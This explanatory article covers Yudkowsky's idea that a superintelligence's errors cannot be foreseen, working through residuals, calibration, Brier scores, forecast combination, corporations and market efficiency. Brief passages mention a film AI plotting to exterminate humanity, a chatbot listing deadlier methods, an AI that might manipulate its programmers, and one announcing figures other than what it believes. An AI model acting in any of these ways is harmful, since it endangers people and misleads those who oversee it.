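# Epistemic efficiency of superintelligence and the predictability of its errors

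## What it means for errors to be unpredictable to someone

An agent's estimates are epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea as a more exact way to talk about machines smarter than people. He modeled it on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that traders cannot reliably predict which way prices will move.

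Yudkowsky's usual example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, might not know the exact number, because no instrument could weigh a star to the last atom. But Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* that people should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. Any good reason they had for expecting an overestimate would also be available to the AI, which could correct its estimate.

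The Arbital article defines an efficient agent as one that "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Most misreadings of this idea come from dropping one of its two qualifiers. The first is that efficiency is relative to a particular observer. A hospital's estimate of how long a patient will stay might be efficient relative to the patient's cousin but not relative to the senior nurse on the ward. The second is that efficiency is limited to a domain. An AI could be efficient relative to every living person on the shapes of proteins and still make foreseeable mistakes about elections. The article reserves the unqualified word "efficient" for an agent whose estimates and actions are both efficient relative to all of humanity and across all domains, and adds that such an agent is almost surely superintelligent.

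An agent must be much better than you for its errors to be unpredictable to you. A chess player who is only moderately stronger than you will usually win, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example to show that the gap must be wide enough that when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own analysis first. One commenter on the Arbital article thought the bar was too high to be of much use. The commenter wrote that efficiency relative to humans means roughly "smarter in every way", whereas most arguments about advanced AI need only a system that is smarter in some ways. The commenter added that neither the safety problem nor the economic value changes in kind at the higher threshold. A reply conceded that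 efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

### The condition as a formula

Arbital gives the definition in words. One natural way to make it exact uses the residual, which is the true value minus the estimate. Write Y for the true value, A for the estimate and R = Y − A for the residual, which is positive when the estimate was too low. Let I stand for everything the observer knows before the truth comes out, including A itself. The estimates are epistemically efficient relative to that observer if, for every question in the domain,

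E[R | I] = 0.

This condition means that the average residual, given what the observer knows, is zero. Because the observer knows A, the condition is equivalent to E[Y | I] = A. Even using all their other information, the observer can do no better on average than to adopt the estimate A.

The average is taken over actual outcomes, not the observer's beliefs. Someone's conviction that the machine underestimates the hydrogen in every star refutes its efficiency only if the stars do hold more hydrogen than it estimated. The formula also assumes that the observer draws every correct conclusion from the available facts, which no person does. A more realistic version requires only that no rule the observer could work out and apply would predict the residual on average.

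Whether an observer can predict a machine's errors has little to do with how accurate the machine is. Suppose a machine estimates that each of many stars contains 100 units of hydrogen. Half the stars turn out to contain 60 and half 140, and the observer can't tell in advance which are which. The residuals are −40 and +40, so every estimate is badly off, but the average residual is zero and the machine is efficient relative to this observer. Suppose a second machine also estimates 100 for each star, and the stars all turn out to contain 102. Its errors are one twentieth the size, but an observer who has noticed the pattern can add 2 to each estimate and be right every time. The second machine is therefore inefficient relative to that observer, even though it is more accurate.

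The second machine has a directional bias, meaning that its average residual, given what the observer knows, is not zero. The first has only scatter, at least for the observer described. If an astronomer has a measurement that separates the 60s from the 140s, the first machine is not efficient relative to her, even though its estimates are the same. Her measurement is side information, a fact that the observer has and the predictor lacks. If all side information were allowed, efficiency would be impossible for trivial reasons, since you know how many coins are in your pocket and a machine that has not looked does not. Arbital's comparison of efficient agents with stock prices refers to people who claim to predict prices from public information, and a similar restriction makes sense for AI.

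An overall average residual of zero is too weak a test of unpredictability, because the observer also knows each estimate. Suppose a machine answers 80 for half the stars and 120 for the other half, but the true values average 90 in the first half and 110 in the second. Its residuals average +10 on the low answers and −10 on the high ones, which cancel to zero. Anyone who can read the answers can still improve them by moving each one 10 units toward the middle.

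Sorting the cases by the truth instead of by the estimate is a mistake in the opposite direction. The first machine answered 100 for stars of 60 and 140. If you collect only the stars that held 140, the machine underestimated all of them, but nobody could have used this pattern to correct its answers, because nobody knew beforehand which stars those were. Similarly, if you list great surprises that a forecaster rated as unlikely, nearly every probability on the list will be too low, even if the forecaster is perfectly efficient.

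### Calibration, the Brier score and what nobody could foresee

Many estimates are probabilities, and the formula covers them if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a certain kind of day, and rain falls on 70% of those days. The residual is +0.3 on the wet days and −0.7 on the dry ones, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. An observer can correctly predict that the forecast will be too low more often than too high, since most of the days will be wet. The direction of the error is unpredictable in the sense that the observer cannot predict a nonzero average, which weights each miss by its size.

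Efficiency also doesn't require confidence. A forecaster who assigns 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is maximally uncertain, yet an observer without special knowledge of the tosses can't predict which way the forecasts will err. A forecaster who assigns 99% to events that happen 90% of the time is nearly certain and usually right, but the forecasts have an average residual of −0.09, which anyone with the track record could exploit.

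A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they assign probability p happen a fraction p of the time. In terms of the formula, calibration is efficiency relative to an observer who knows only the forecast. This makes it a weak requirement. A commenter on *Expected creative surprises*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that a forecaster who gives every possibility equal probability will always be calibrated. For example, if each question has four possible answers and exactly one is right, then a quarter of all the answers are right, so a forecaster who assigns 25% to every answer is calibrated without contributing any knowledge.

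A forecaster can be calibrated without being efficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But half the mornings are cloudy, and rain follows 50% of the cloudy mornings and only 10% of the clear ones. Anyone who looks out of the window can therefore predict that the residual will average +0.2 on cloudy mornings and −0.2 on clear ones. The forecaster is efficient relative to someone who sees only the forecast, but not relative to someone who can also see the sky.

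The Brier score puts a size on the difference. It is the average squared gap between probability forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The constant forecast of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The person at the window, who forecasts 50% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones, scores 0.25 on the first and 0.09 on the second, or 0.17 overall. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the foreseeable residual, 0.2, and that is no coincidence. Any such score splits into two parts:

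E[(Y − A)²] = E[(E[Y | I] − A)²] + E[(Y − E[Y | I])²].

The first term on the right is the part of the error that the observer could remove, which is 0.04 in the example. The second term, 0.17, is the error that would remain after the observer made the best possible use of what he knows. The forecasts are efficient relative to the observer when the first term is zero, which means that he cannot lower their expected score by changing them.

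If the look of the sky is all the information available, the remaining 0.17 is irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no predictor with that information could foresee. Weather radar would reduce it by adding information. For a fair coin the irreducible part is 0.25, and a superintelligence with no view of the toss would score exactly that. A score alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a forecaster is efficient. A forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 99% of the time scores 0.018, far better than anyone can do on coins, but nearly half of that (0.0081) comes from an error that an observer with the record could correct. To learn whether a forecaster is efficient, someone has to try to improve the forecasts and see whether they succeed.

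### The parallel notion for actions

Arbital pairs epistemic efficiency with instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy serves the agent's own goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. In the usual example, Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, makes a move that looks weak to an amateur, and a sensible amateur looks for what he himself has missed. Carlsen is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, and may well lose to it. But *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this doesn't mean an unaided amateur could find the moves Carlsen should have played.

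In games, the counterpart of bias is a habit of making moves that winning doesn't require. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives the example of a chess program from 1985, which might visibly move its queen more often than it needed to in order to win. An ordinary player can't detect any such habit in a program from 2015, so the player's only explanation for any given move is that it probably led to a win.

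One kind of efficiency can exist without the other. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. The mistake continued because they had no way to profit by correcting it. The company was plainly not choosing the best strategy outsiders could think of, but its share price may still have been an efficient estimate of its value, given that mistake. From here on, the subject is epistemic efficiency.

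### Where the term comes from

Arbital was a website for explanatory articles, mainly on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It never caught on, and LessWrong later imported its contents. An index of Arbital pages lists Yudkowsky as the editor of the efficiency article, but the article is undated. LessWrong's announcement of the import, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, dates the writing to "circa 2015-2017". Two other pages suggest the early end of that range. Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties* (2015), a companion page, was last edited on 18 December 2015, and the page on the time-machine metaphor uses a 2015 chess engine as its up-to-date example. Neither page establishes when the efficiency article was written, so it can only be dated to 2015–2017.

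Yudkowsky then developed the market side of the idea in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about when a person can expect to know better than established institutions. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts the price of a heavily traded stock with the policy of Japan's central bank. Anyone who spots an error in the stock price can make money by correcting it, but nobody outside the bank's governing board could correct an error in its policy. Yudkowsky would not have second-guessed the stock price, but he had sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he did not think it presumptuous for an outsider to do so.

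The 2025 supplement reuses the hydrogen example, with advanced aliens in place of the superintelligence and the Sun in place of an unnamed star. It calls the general idea "relative efficiency", which includes the first of the two qualifiers in the name. Arbital had already described the 1985 chess program as not "relatively efficient". *If Anyone Builds It* also calls the economists' choice of word unfortunate, since people take "efficient" to mean that markets are wise or just, and suggests that "inexploitable prices hypothesis" would have caused less trouble.

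The definition's wording also changed slightly. Arbital's version concerns directional biases in estimates; in the supplement, Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict "any of the ways Alice is mistaken". The newer phrase seems to cover more. Suppose Alice estimates 100 for each star and gives a 90% chance that the true value lies between 95 and 105, but it does so only 60% of the time, with misses split evenly above and below the range. Her estimates of 100 have no directional bias, but Bob can predict that she will be overconfident. The two definitions agree if every probability Alice states also counts as an estimate, because her 90% then has an average residual of −0.3.

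## The argument that a superintelligence would correct any error we could foresee

People need some basis for expecting an error before they can foresee it. Suppose they expect a superintelligence's estimates of the hydrogen in stars to come out 10% too high. They might know of a flaw in the usual method of weighing stars or have a record of earlier estimates. Arbital's argument is that the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate before announcing it.

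The argument therefore applies only to finished estimates, and a superintelligence's first drafts could be full of foreseeable mistakes. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the argument with a deliberately silly prediction about the advanced aliens in its version of the example. Someone predicts that the aliens will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are and so guess about 10% too low. A person can think of this in a few seconds, so it is hard to believe that the aliens never did.

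A single correction removes the bias that an observer can predict, so the machine doesn't need to correct its estimate again each time that observer checks it. Let b be the average residual that the observer can predict, so that E[R | I] = b. If the machine adds b to its estimate A, the new estimate A + b equals E[Y | I], and the same observer can no longer predict an average error in it. The correction also lowers the average squared error, so a machine that could work out b and aimed at accuracy would have no reason to leave it out.

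### A proof from two premises

One reader of the Arbital article tried to turn this reasoning into a proof that a superintelligence is efficient at every task. The proof, posted as a comment, has two premises:

- An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
- Superintelligences are "definitionally better" than humans at predicting the residual errors of their own predictions.

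Suppose that a superintelligence has a residual error on some task and that people can predict it. Since the superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors, it can predict this one too. It therefore knows about a bias that it has not corrected, which contradicts the premise that it corrects every bias it knows about. So people cannot predict a superintelligence's residual error on any task, which means that it is efficient at every task.

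The comment as posted ends differently, with the words "a superintelligence cannot be efficient at any task". This is a slip, since it is the opposite of what the proof is meant to show and of the conclusion the commenter states at the beginning.

A more serious problem is that the proof requires a superintelligence to be able to find every bias that any person can find, and being better than people overall does not guarantee that. Suppose a machine's estimates contain ten biases, one in each of ten fields, and the machine can find nine of them while people can find only the tenth. The machine is far better than people at finding its own biases, but people can still predict its errors in the tenth field. Reading the premise as a claim about each field separately doesn't help, because the same thing can happen with ten kinds of case within a field.

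### What the argument takes for granted

The argument also depends on several assumptions that the proof leaves out, including that the machine has the information we have. Besides private facts, a machine may lack the record of its own errors. Suppose a machine estimated the hydrogen in 1,000 stars last year, and astronomers later found that the estimates were 2% too high on average. If nobody gave the machine these results, the astronomers can predict that this year's estimates will also be too high, and the machine may be unable to discover this through further reasoning.

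The assumption is much safer when people have already published the correction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about plans in *If Anyone Builds It*. Their example is the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the air and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the AI had more effective methods, and it listed many. If GPT-4o got these ideas from the internet, they add, then the AI in the film was not intelligent enough to try reading the internet.

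Information is of little use to a machine that can't represent what the information implies. Arbital acknowledges that efficiency requires the agent to always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any human or human institution uses. Suppose a machine can fit only straight lines to data, and the true values at the points −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line is flat at 2/3, with residuals of +1/3, −2/3 and +1/3. The residuals average zero, and a million more measurements at the same points would not change them. But anyone who can fit a curve to the data can see that the machine's estimate is too high at 0.

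A designer might deliberately limit the hypotheses a machine can consider, for example by forbidding it to model human minds in detail so that it can't manipulate its programmers. Ordinary people might then foresee errors in its predictions of human behavior, but only if the hypotheses that they can consider and the machine can't are sometimes true.

A machine might also be able to work out a correction but never make the effort. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Yudkowsky's institute MIRI expects artificial general intelligence to specialize in some domains and neglect others. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's assumption in his book *Superintelligence* that a self-improving AI would tend to learn skills like electrical engineering before skills like impressionist painting, because engineering serves a wider variety of goals.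 An AI that had neglected painting might misjudge a painting's sale price in ways an art dealer could foresee. A person who spends a week on a question might also find an error in an estimate that a machine made in a second, even if the machine would have found the error within a minute. The argument is therefore stronger for questions the machine has some reason to work on.

The argument also assumes that the machine can tell sound corrections from unsound ones. Some people will think its estimate is 10% too high and others 10% too low, and a machine that can follow all human reasoning can follow both arguments, so applying every correction it could think of would not make it more accurate. This assumption is less demanding than it may appear, because human critics face the same problem. If nobody can tell in advance which critic is right, the one who turns out to be right was lucky and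 did not foresee the error. The assumption fails only if some person or method can reliably pick out the sound corrections and the machine can't.

Such people may exist in fields where experts rely on judgment they can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient will stay in hospital longer than a machine predicts without being able to say why. The machine can't repeat her reasoning step by step, but it could learn from a record of her past hunches how much weight to give them.

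Finally, the argument assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, which holds only if the AI's goal is to make accurate estimates. Suppose a hospital will need 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 beds next week, each with equal probability. Every unused bed costs one unit and every missing bed costs three. An estimate of 100 has an average cost of 24 units, while an estimate of 110 has an average cost of 18, the lowest possible. A machine that minimizes cost will therefore estimate 110, although the average number needed is 100. Anyone who knows the costs can predict that its average residual will be −10, and a more intelligent machine would give the same estimate.

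*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that Elliott and Timmermann (2004) found that the best weights for combining forecasts depend strongly on how much worse it is to err in one direction than the other. In the hospital example, the machine's beliefs may still be efficient, since it might correctly answer 100 if someone asked for the average. The argument can therefore apply to what a machine believes without applying to what it announces, which affects how far people should trust an AI with goals of its own.

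### Why greater accuracy is not enough

A machine can be much more accurate than a person even though the person's estimates still help to predict its errors. Suppose a machine and a person each estimate the amount of hydrogen in many stars, and neither is too high or too low on average. For each star, let A be the machine's estimate and H the person's. Let sA be the typical size of the machine's errors, measured as the square root of their average square, and let sH be the same measure for the person. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the two tend to err in the same direction.

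An observer who sees both estimates can combine them into (1 − w)A + wH, where w is the weight on the person's estimate. This moves the machine's estimate a fraction w of the way toward the person's. The residual of the combination is the same mixture of the two residuals, so its average square is

(1 − w)²·sA² + w²·sH² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH.

Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

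w = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH).

Bates and Granger introduced this way of choosing weights in 1969. *Forecast combinations* explains that the combination has an error variance no greater than that of the best individual forecast. If the best weight on the person is not zero, the observer can improve on the machine, so the machine is not efficient relative to that observer.

Suppose the person's errors are typically three times as large as the machine's (sA = 1 and sH = 3). The table shows the best weight for three values of the correlation, and the best combined estimate when the machine's answer is 100 and the person's is 104.

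| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the person | Best combined estimate | Average squared error (machine alone: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.4 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 99.5 | 0.9 |

When the errors are unrelated, the person's estimate is like a second measurement from a worse instrument, and giving it a small weight reduces the average squared error by 10%. When the correlation is 0.6, the observer should move the machine's estimate away from the person's. Such a correlation might arise if both relied on the same faulty star catalog, the person more heavily. A person's estimate well above the machine's would then suggest that the catalog had made both estimates too high.

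Negative weights can be hard to use because the observer has to estimate them from past cases. *Too similar to combine?*, a study of negative weights in forecast combination, finds that they arise when highly correlated forecasts with similar variances are combined, and that the estimated weights then vary widely. The usual practice is to set negative weights to zero. The study tested a new strategy on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found improvements over equal weighting of more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Improving on equal weighting doesn't show that weaker forecasters can be used to correct the best one.

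Only a correlation of exactly 1/3 makes the person's estimate useless in this example. In general, the best weight is zero when r = sA/sH. The reason becomes clear if you split the person's error into two parts:

Y − H = (Y − A) + (A − H).

The person's error is the machine's error plus the gap between the two estimates. If the machine is efficient relative to an observer who sees both estimates, the gap can't help the observer predict the machine's error. The gap must therefore be noise unrelated to the machine's error, as if the person had copied the machine's answer carelessly. This condition is necessary for efficiency but not sufficient, because the observer might know of some other pattern in the machine's errors, such as a tendency to overestimate large stars.

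Econometricians have a similar concept called forecast encompassing. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) describes its simplest form. If one forecast contains no useful information that its rival lacks, no convex combination of the two (one with weights between 0 and 1) will have a smaller squared error than the rival alone. Epistemic efficiency is stricter because it also rules out improvements that use negative weights. The machine in the last row of the table would meet the convex condition, but an observer could still correct it.

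Widening the gap in ability doesn't necessarily make the machine more efficient. Suppose the person's errors become ten times as large as the machine's. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the person falls to about 0.01, and the combination reduces the average squared error by only 1%, so the machine is close to efficient. But if the correlation stays at 0.6, the reduction rises from 10% to about 28%. The machine is now so accurate that the gap between the two estimates is almost exactly the person's error, which is still a good predictor of the machine's. A large advantage in accuracy makes the machine nearly efficient only if the mistakes it shares with people also become less important. A machine that learned from human writing might keep some of those mistakes.

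### Is the claim true by definition?

The same mathematics applies to the premise that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors. The machine and the person are both estimating the machine's residual, and the person's estimate could improve the machine's even if the machine's is much more accurate. So "definitionally better" has to mean that the machine can use everything that helps people predict its errors.

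You could define a superintelligence as an intellect that would correct any error we could foresee, but that definition would assume nearly the whole conclusion. You would also still have to find out whether a particular machine met the definition by looking for predictable patterns in its errors, which is how you would test whether it is efficient. Bostrom's widely used definition is weaker. It requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest, which leaves room for a few domains where people can still foresee its mistakes.

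The substantive claim is that machines will become efficient as they become more capable. A reply in the Arbital discussion defends it by calling efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", but doesn't specify how much power is enough or explain why. More cognitive power would plausibly help a machine consider more hypotheses and judge which corrections are sound, but it would not supply a missing record of past errors or by itself make the machine care about accuracy or the question at hand. Mathematicians have made parts of the argument exact by proving theorems about specified observers and patterns.

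### What the concept is for, and whether corporations qualify

The reply was to the commenter who thought efficiency was too high a bar to be of much use. The commenter believed that the only fundamental change at that threshold is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The commenter also thought that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume, as a first step, an AI that is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

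The reply also gives reasons for keeping the concept of efficiency even if many arguments can do without it. The concept is a short answer to claims that a very capable AI will believe something for a reason that a person could easily improve on. It has precedents in market prices and superhuman game-playing. It also helps distinguish important superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations".

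The reply goes too far, however, in dismissing as irrelevant any AI that isn't efficient in some domain, on the ground that such an AI couldn't even play superhuman chess. According to the Arbital article itself, the chess programs of its day were far better than any human player, but not so good that every apparent mistake had to be a clever move. Such a program is superhuman without being efficient relative to all humans. The reply is right only if "efficient" means efficient relative to an ordinary player.

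Some people think of corporations as superintelligences that already exist. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that intelligent robots were very unlikely to take over the world, but that few people recognized that they already shared it with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about artificial general intelligence, describes a stronger version of this view, in which corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence because they can outperform individual humans across a range of cognitive tasks and pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's overall goals.

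Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* replies that a corporation's advantage depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played much better than its strongest player. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

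Arbital argues that corporations are not epistemically efficient either, except perhaps the very few that run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events. Even these companies would be efficient only in limited domains, and only if the markets had enough participation and subsidy. Arbital suggests that other companies may avoid such markets because the predictions often embarrass overconfident managers. If so, the premise that an agent corrects any bias it knows about fails for corporations, because their managers prefer not to learn about their own errors.

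AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, in that they come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. They can do things far beyond any one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone, as long as they can divide the work into pieces that individual people can handle. But Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than existing human groups.

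Arbital's efficiency article concludes that because corporations are not efficient, they are not superintelligences. That follows only if every superintelligence must be efficient, but the article's definition implies only that anything efficient in every domain is a superintelligence. The commenter agreed that a corporation might not be a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but thought this had little bearing on how people use the analogy. The commenter argued that people can reasonably ask how to align an organization with human values, and that many solutions to the AI alignment problem would also apply to organizations. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and both sides could accept that corporations make foreseeable mistakes.

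Those mistakes are a problem for the simplest version of the accessibility argument. Suppose a company announces that a product will be ready in June, although several of its engineers know that it will take until September. The company has access to the correction but makes the error anyway, so a system also needs some way of getting corrections into its final estimate. Another commenter wondered why competition had not already produced companies that do this well, since they should eventually outcompete the others.

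Arbital gives reasons to expect an AI to do better than a company. An AI could use more computing power to run one large mind with fast internal communication, whereas a company has to hire more people, who must explain things to one another in words. An AI could also run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These advantages depend on the AI's design, and an AI made of many poorly coordinated parts could repeat the company's mistake about the release date.

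## What financial markets show about unpredictable errors

Arbital's main real-world comparison for epistemic efficiency is share prices, but only short-term prices in heavily traded markets. Arbital claims that nobody can reliably and repeatedly predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. Share prices can reflect corrections that a company ignores. An engineer who knows that a product will be late may be unable to get the company to change its announcement, but an outside analyst who works out the same thing can sell the company's shares, which lowers their price.

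### How trading removes an error

If Anyone Builds It explains the mechanism with the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. and expects the company to make a lot of money. But the people who sold him a share for $14.81 have presumably heard of Super Mario too, and they still chose to sell at that price. The uncle might answer that his seller was a pension-fund manager who never plays video games.

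Knowing more than the seller doesn't help a buyer, because the share price doesn't depend on what one seller knows. Suppose nobody in finance had heard of Super Mario, and Nintendo shares cost a dollar. The first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy them for a profit, which would push the price up. It would keep buying until the shares cost as much as it thought they were worth, and by then the price would reflect what it had learned.

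Trading removes foreseeable price changes in the same way. If traders knew that a $100 share would sell for $110 next month, they would buy it today until it cost nearly $110. The rise would happen now, leaving only unforeseen changes for next month. One commenter on the Arbital article had felt this in a markets game against stronger players, where any single bet might make money, because the market might well be wrong, but betting would lose money on average.

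*Inadequate Equilibria* describes the effort behind these prices. Firms offer millions of dollars to people with physics doctorates, give them enormous computing clusters and pay them more if they beat a benchmark. Traders soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can veto a correction. Yudkowsky estimates that someone who spots a 1% systematic error can earn a billion dollars by correcting it. Even so, *If Anyone Builds It* mentions some of its authors' friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. It concludes only that you can't beat the market in most stocks most of the time.

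### Fama's definition and its three forms

The standard statement of the efficient market hypothesis comes from the economist Eugene Fama, who called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information (*Efficient Capital Markets*, 1970). He pointed out that nobody can test this without specifying what return investors should expect. Investors usually want to be paid for holding a risky share, so the best forecast of next month's price is normally a little above today's. If a share costs $100 and a fair return for its risk is 0.7% a month, the forecast is $100.70.

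Fama's condition is that next month's price Y differs from the fair-return forecast A by zero on average, given the available information I. He called this a "fair game". In symbols, E[R | I] = 0, where R is the difference between Y and A.

The three forms of the hypothesis differ in what the observer knows:

- The weak form says that past prices don't help anyone predict the residual.
- The semi-strong form says the same of all obviously public information, such as annual reports.
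- The strong form includes private information as well. Fama treated it as a benchmark and didn't expect it to be exactly true.

The early evidence supported the weak form fairly well. Daily returns had a slight positive correlation with the previous day's, but exploiting it would have required such frequent trading that even the lowest commissions would have absorbed the profit. Large price changes tended to follow large price changes, but in an unpredictable direction, so a trader could expect a large error the next day without knowing its sign.

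To test the semi-strong form, Fama and three colleagues studied 940 stock splits, in which a company divides each of its shares into several. In 672 cases, the company's dividends then grew faster than the market average. Buying after every split would still have earned little more than the market, because on average prices hardly moved relative to it in the following year. They rose slightly when the dividend increase came and fell sharply when it didn't, and the two effects canceled out. The prices were wrong in most individual cases but right on average, like a calibrated forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

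The strong form failed, as Fama expected. Company insiders and "specialists" both profited from side information. The insiders had private knowledge of their own firms, and the specialists, who were dealers on the exchange, could see customers' unfilled orders.

### Professional investors against the index

If public information made errors in share prices foreseeable, professional fund managers should be able to foresee them. Fama's review describes Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964. Jensen compared each fund with an equally risky mixture of the S&P index and a safe asset.

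| Costs taken out of the funds' returns | Funds that did worse than the mixture | Average difference after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All costs, including sales charges | 89 of 115 | −14.6% |
| All except sales charges | 72 of 115 | −8.9% |
| Only brokerage commissions | 58 of 115 | −2.5% |
| None (commissions estimated) | not reported | +0.09% |

Before costs, the fund managers' choice of shares added almost nothing to returns. Funds that did well in one part of the decade were no more likely than other funds to do well in another part.

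Recent figures are similar. According to Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026), 79% of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025, and a majority beat it in only three of 25 years. The count treats funds that closed as failures, because leaving them out would make the results look better than they were. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95% of all domestic stock funds trailed a broader index over the 20 years to 2025.

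These percentages are weaker evidence of efficiency than they appear. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs they earn the market's return on average, however many errors its prices contain. One investor's gain from an error is another's loss, and fees push the typical fund below the index. Fees aren't the only reason funds fall behind. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of institutional accounts invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 even before fees. A few giant companies can also lift an index so much that most managers trail it, whatever their skill.

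Persistence is a better test, since managers who could foresee errors should keep outperforming. The *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, also from S&P Dow Jones Indices, found that funds in the top half stayed there over five years less often than they would by chance.

Funds did better in some less heavily traded markets. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of international small-company funds trailed their benchmarks in the first half of 2026, compared with 67% of funds for large American companies. This might mean that prices in those markets contain more foreseeable errors, but six months is a short time. Ganti and colleagues also note that the small-company benchmark was unusually easy to beat, and that managers could gain by holding larger companies.

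### Prices that move too much

The most serious challenge to efficiency concerns the general level of share prices over several years. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, started from the idea that a share is worth the dividends it will pay. He took a price index, p, and calculated what each year's price would have been if investors had known all later dividends. Call this figure p*. If p is the best available forecast of p*, the forecast error u = p* − p can't be correlated with p, because anyone could use such a correlation to improve the forecast. The variances therefore add up:

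var(p*) = var(p) + var(u).

So prices should vary less than the value they forecast. Shiller found that they varied five to thirteen times as much. For the S&P index from 1871 to 1979, after removing long-run growth, the standard deviation was 50.1 for prices (p) and 9.0 for the value they forecast (p*). For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8.

High share prices tended to be too high and low ones too low, which was also the flaw in the machine that answered only 80 or 120. Shiller confirmed that shares tended to do poorly in the year after their price was high, but the price accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the S&P's unexpected yearly changes.

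The economists Flavin and Kleidon later argued that small samples bias Shiller's test. A reappraisal by Anghel and Caraiani (2021) gives its conclusion in its title, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*.

Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen. In its announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that nobody can predict share prices over the next few days or weeks, but it is "quite possible" to foresee their broad course over three to five years.

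The two findings are compatible because a large error can disappear slowly. Suppose the market is 20% too high and takes five years to correct. The correction lowers returns by about 4 percentage points a year, much less than the 17.6-point standard deviation of yearly returns in Shiller's S&P data. Over one month the effect is about a third of a point, which a trader could hardly detect, let alone profit from.

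### Foreseeable errors or fair pay for risk

Shiller assumed in his test that the fair return on shares was constant. If investors instead demand a higher return when they are afraid, prices will fall at those times and rise faster than usual afterwards. An observer can predict the rise, but it may only be fair pay for holding shares when others didn't want to.

Economists call this difficulty the joint-hypothesis problem. Researchers can't measure unexpected returns without first assuming a model of expected ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Understanding Asset Prices*, 2013). A pattern in the unexpected returns could therefore mean that the prices are wrong or that the model is wrong.

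The same problem affects individual success stories, because steady profits may come from taking risks that haven't yet gone wrong. Arbital gives the example of someone who consistently makes money with a simple strategy of selling options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. Traders suspect that such a strategy will occasionally lose everything it has gained, and compare it to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

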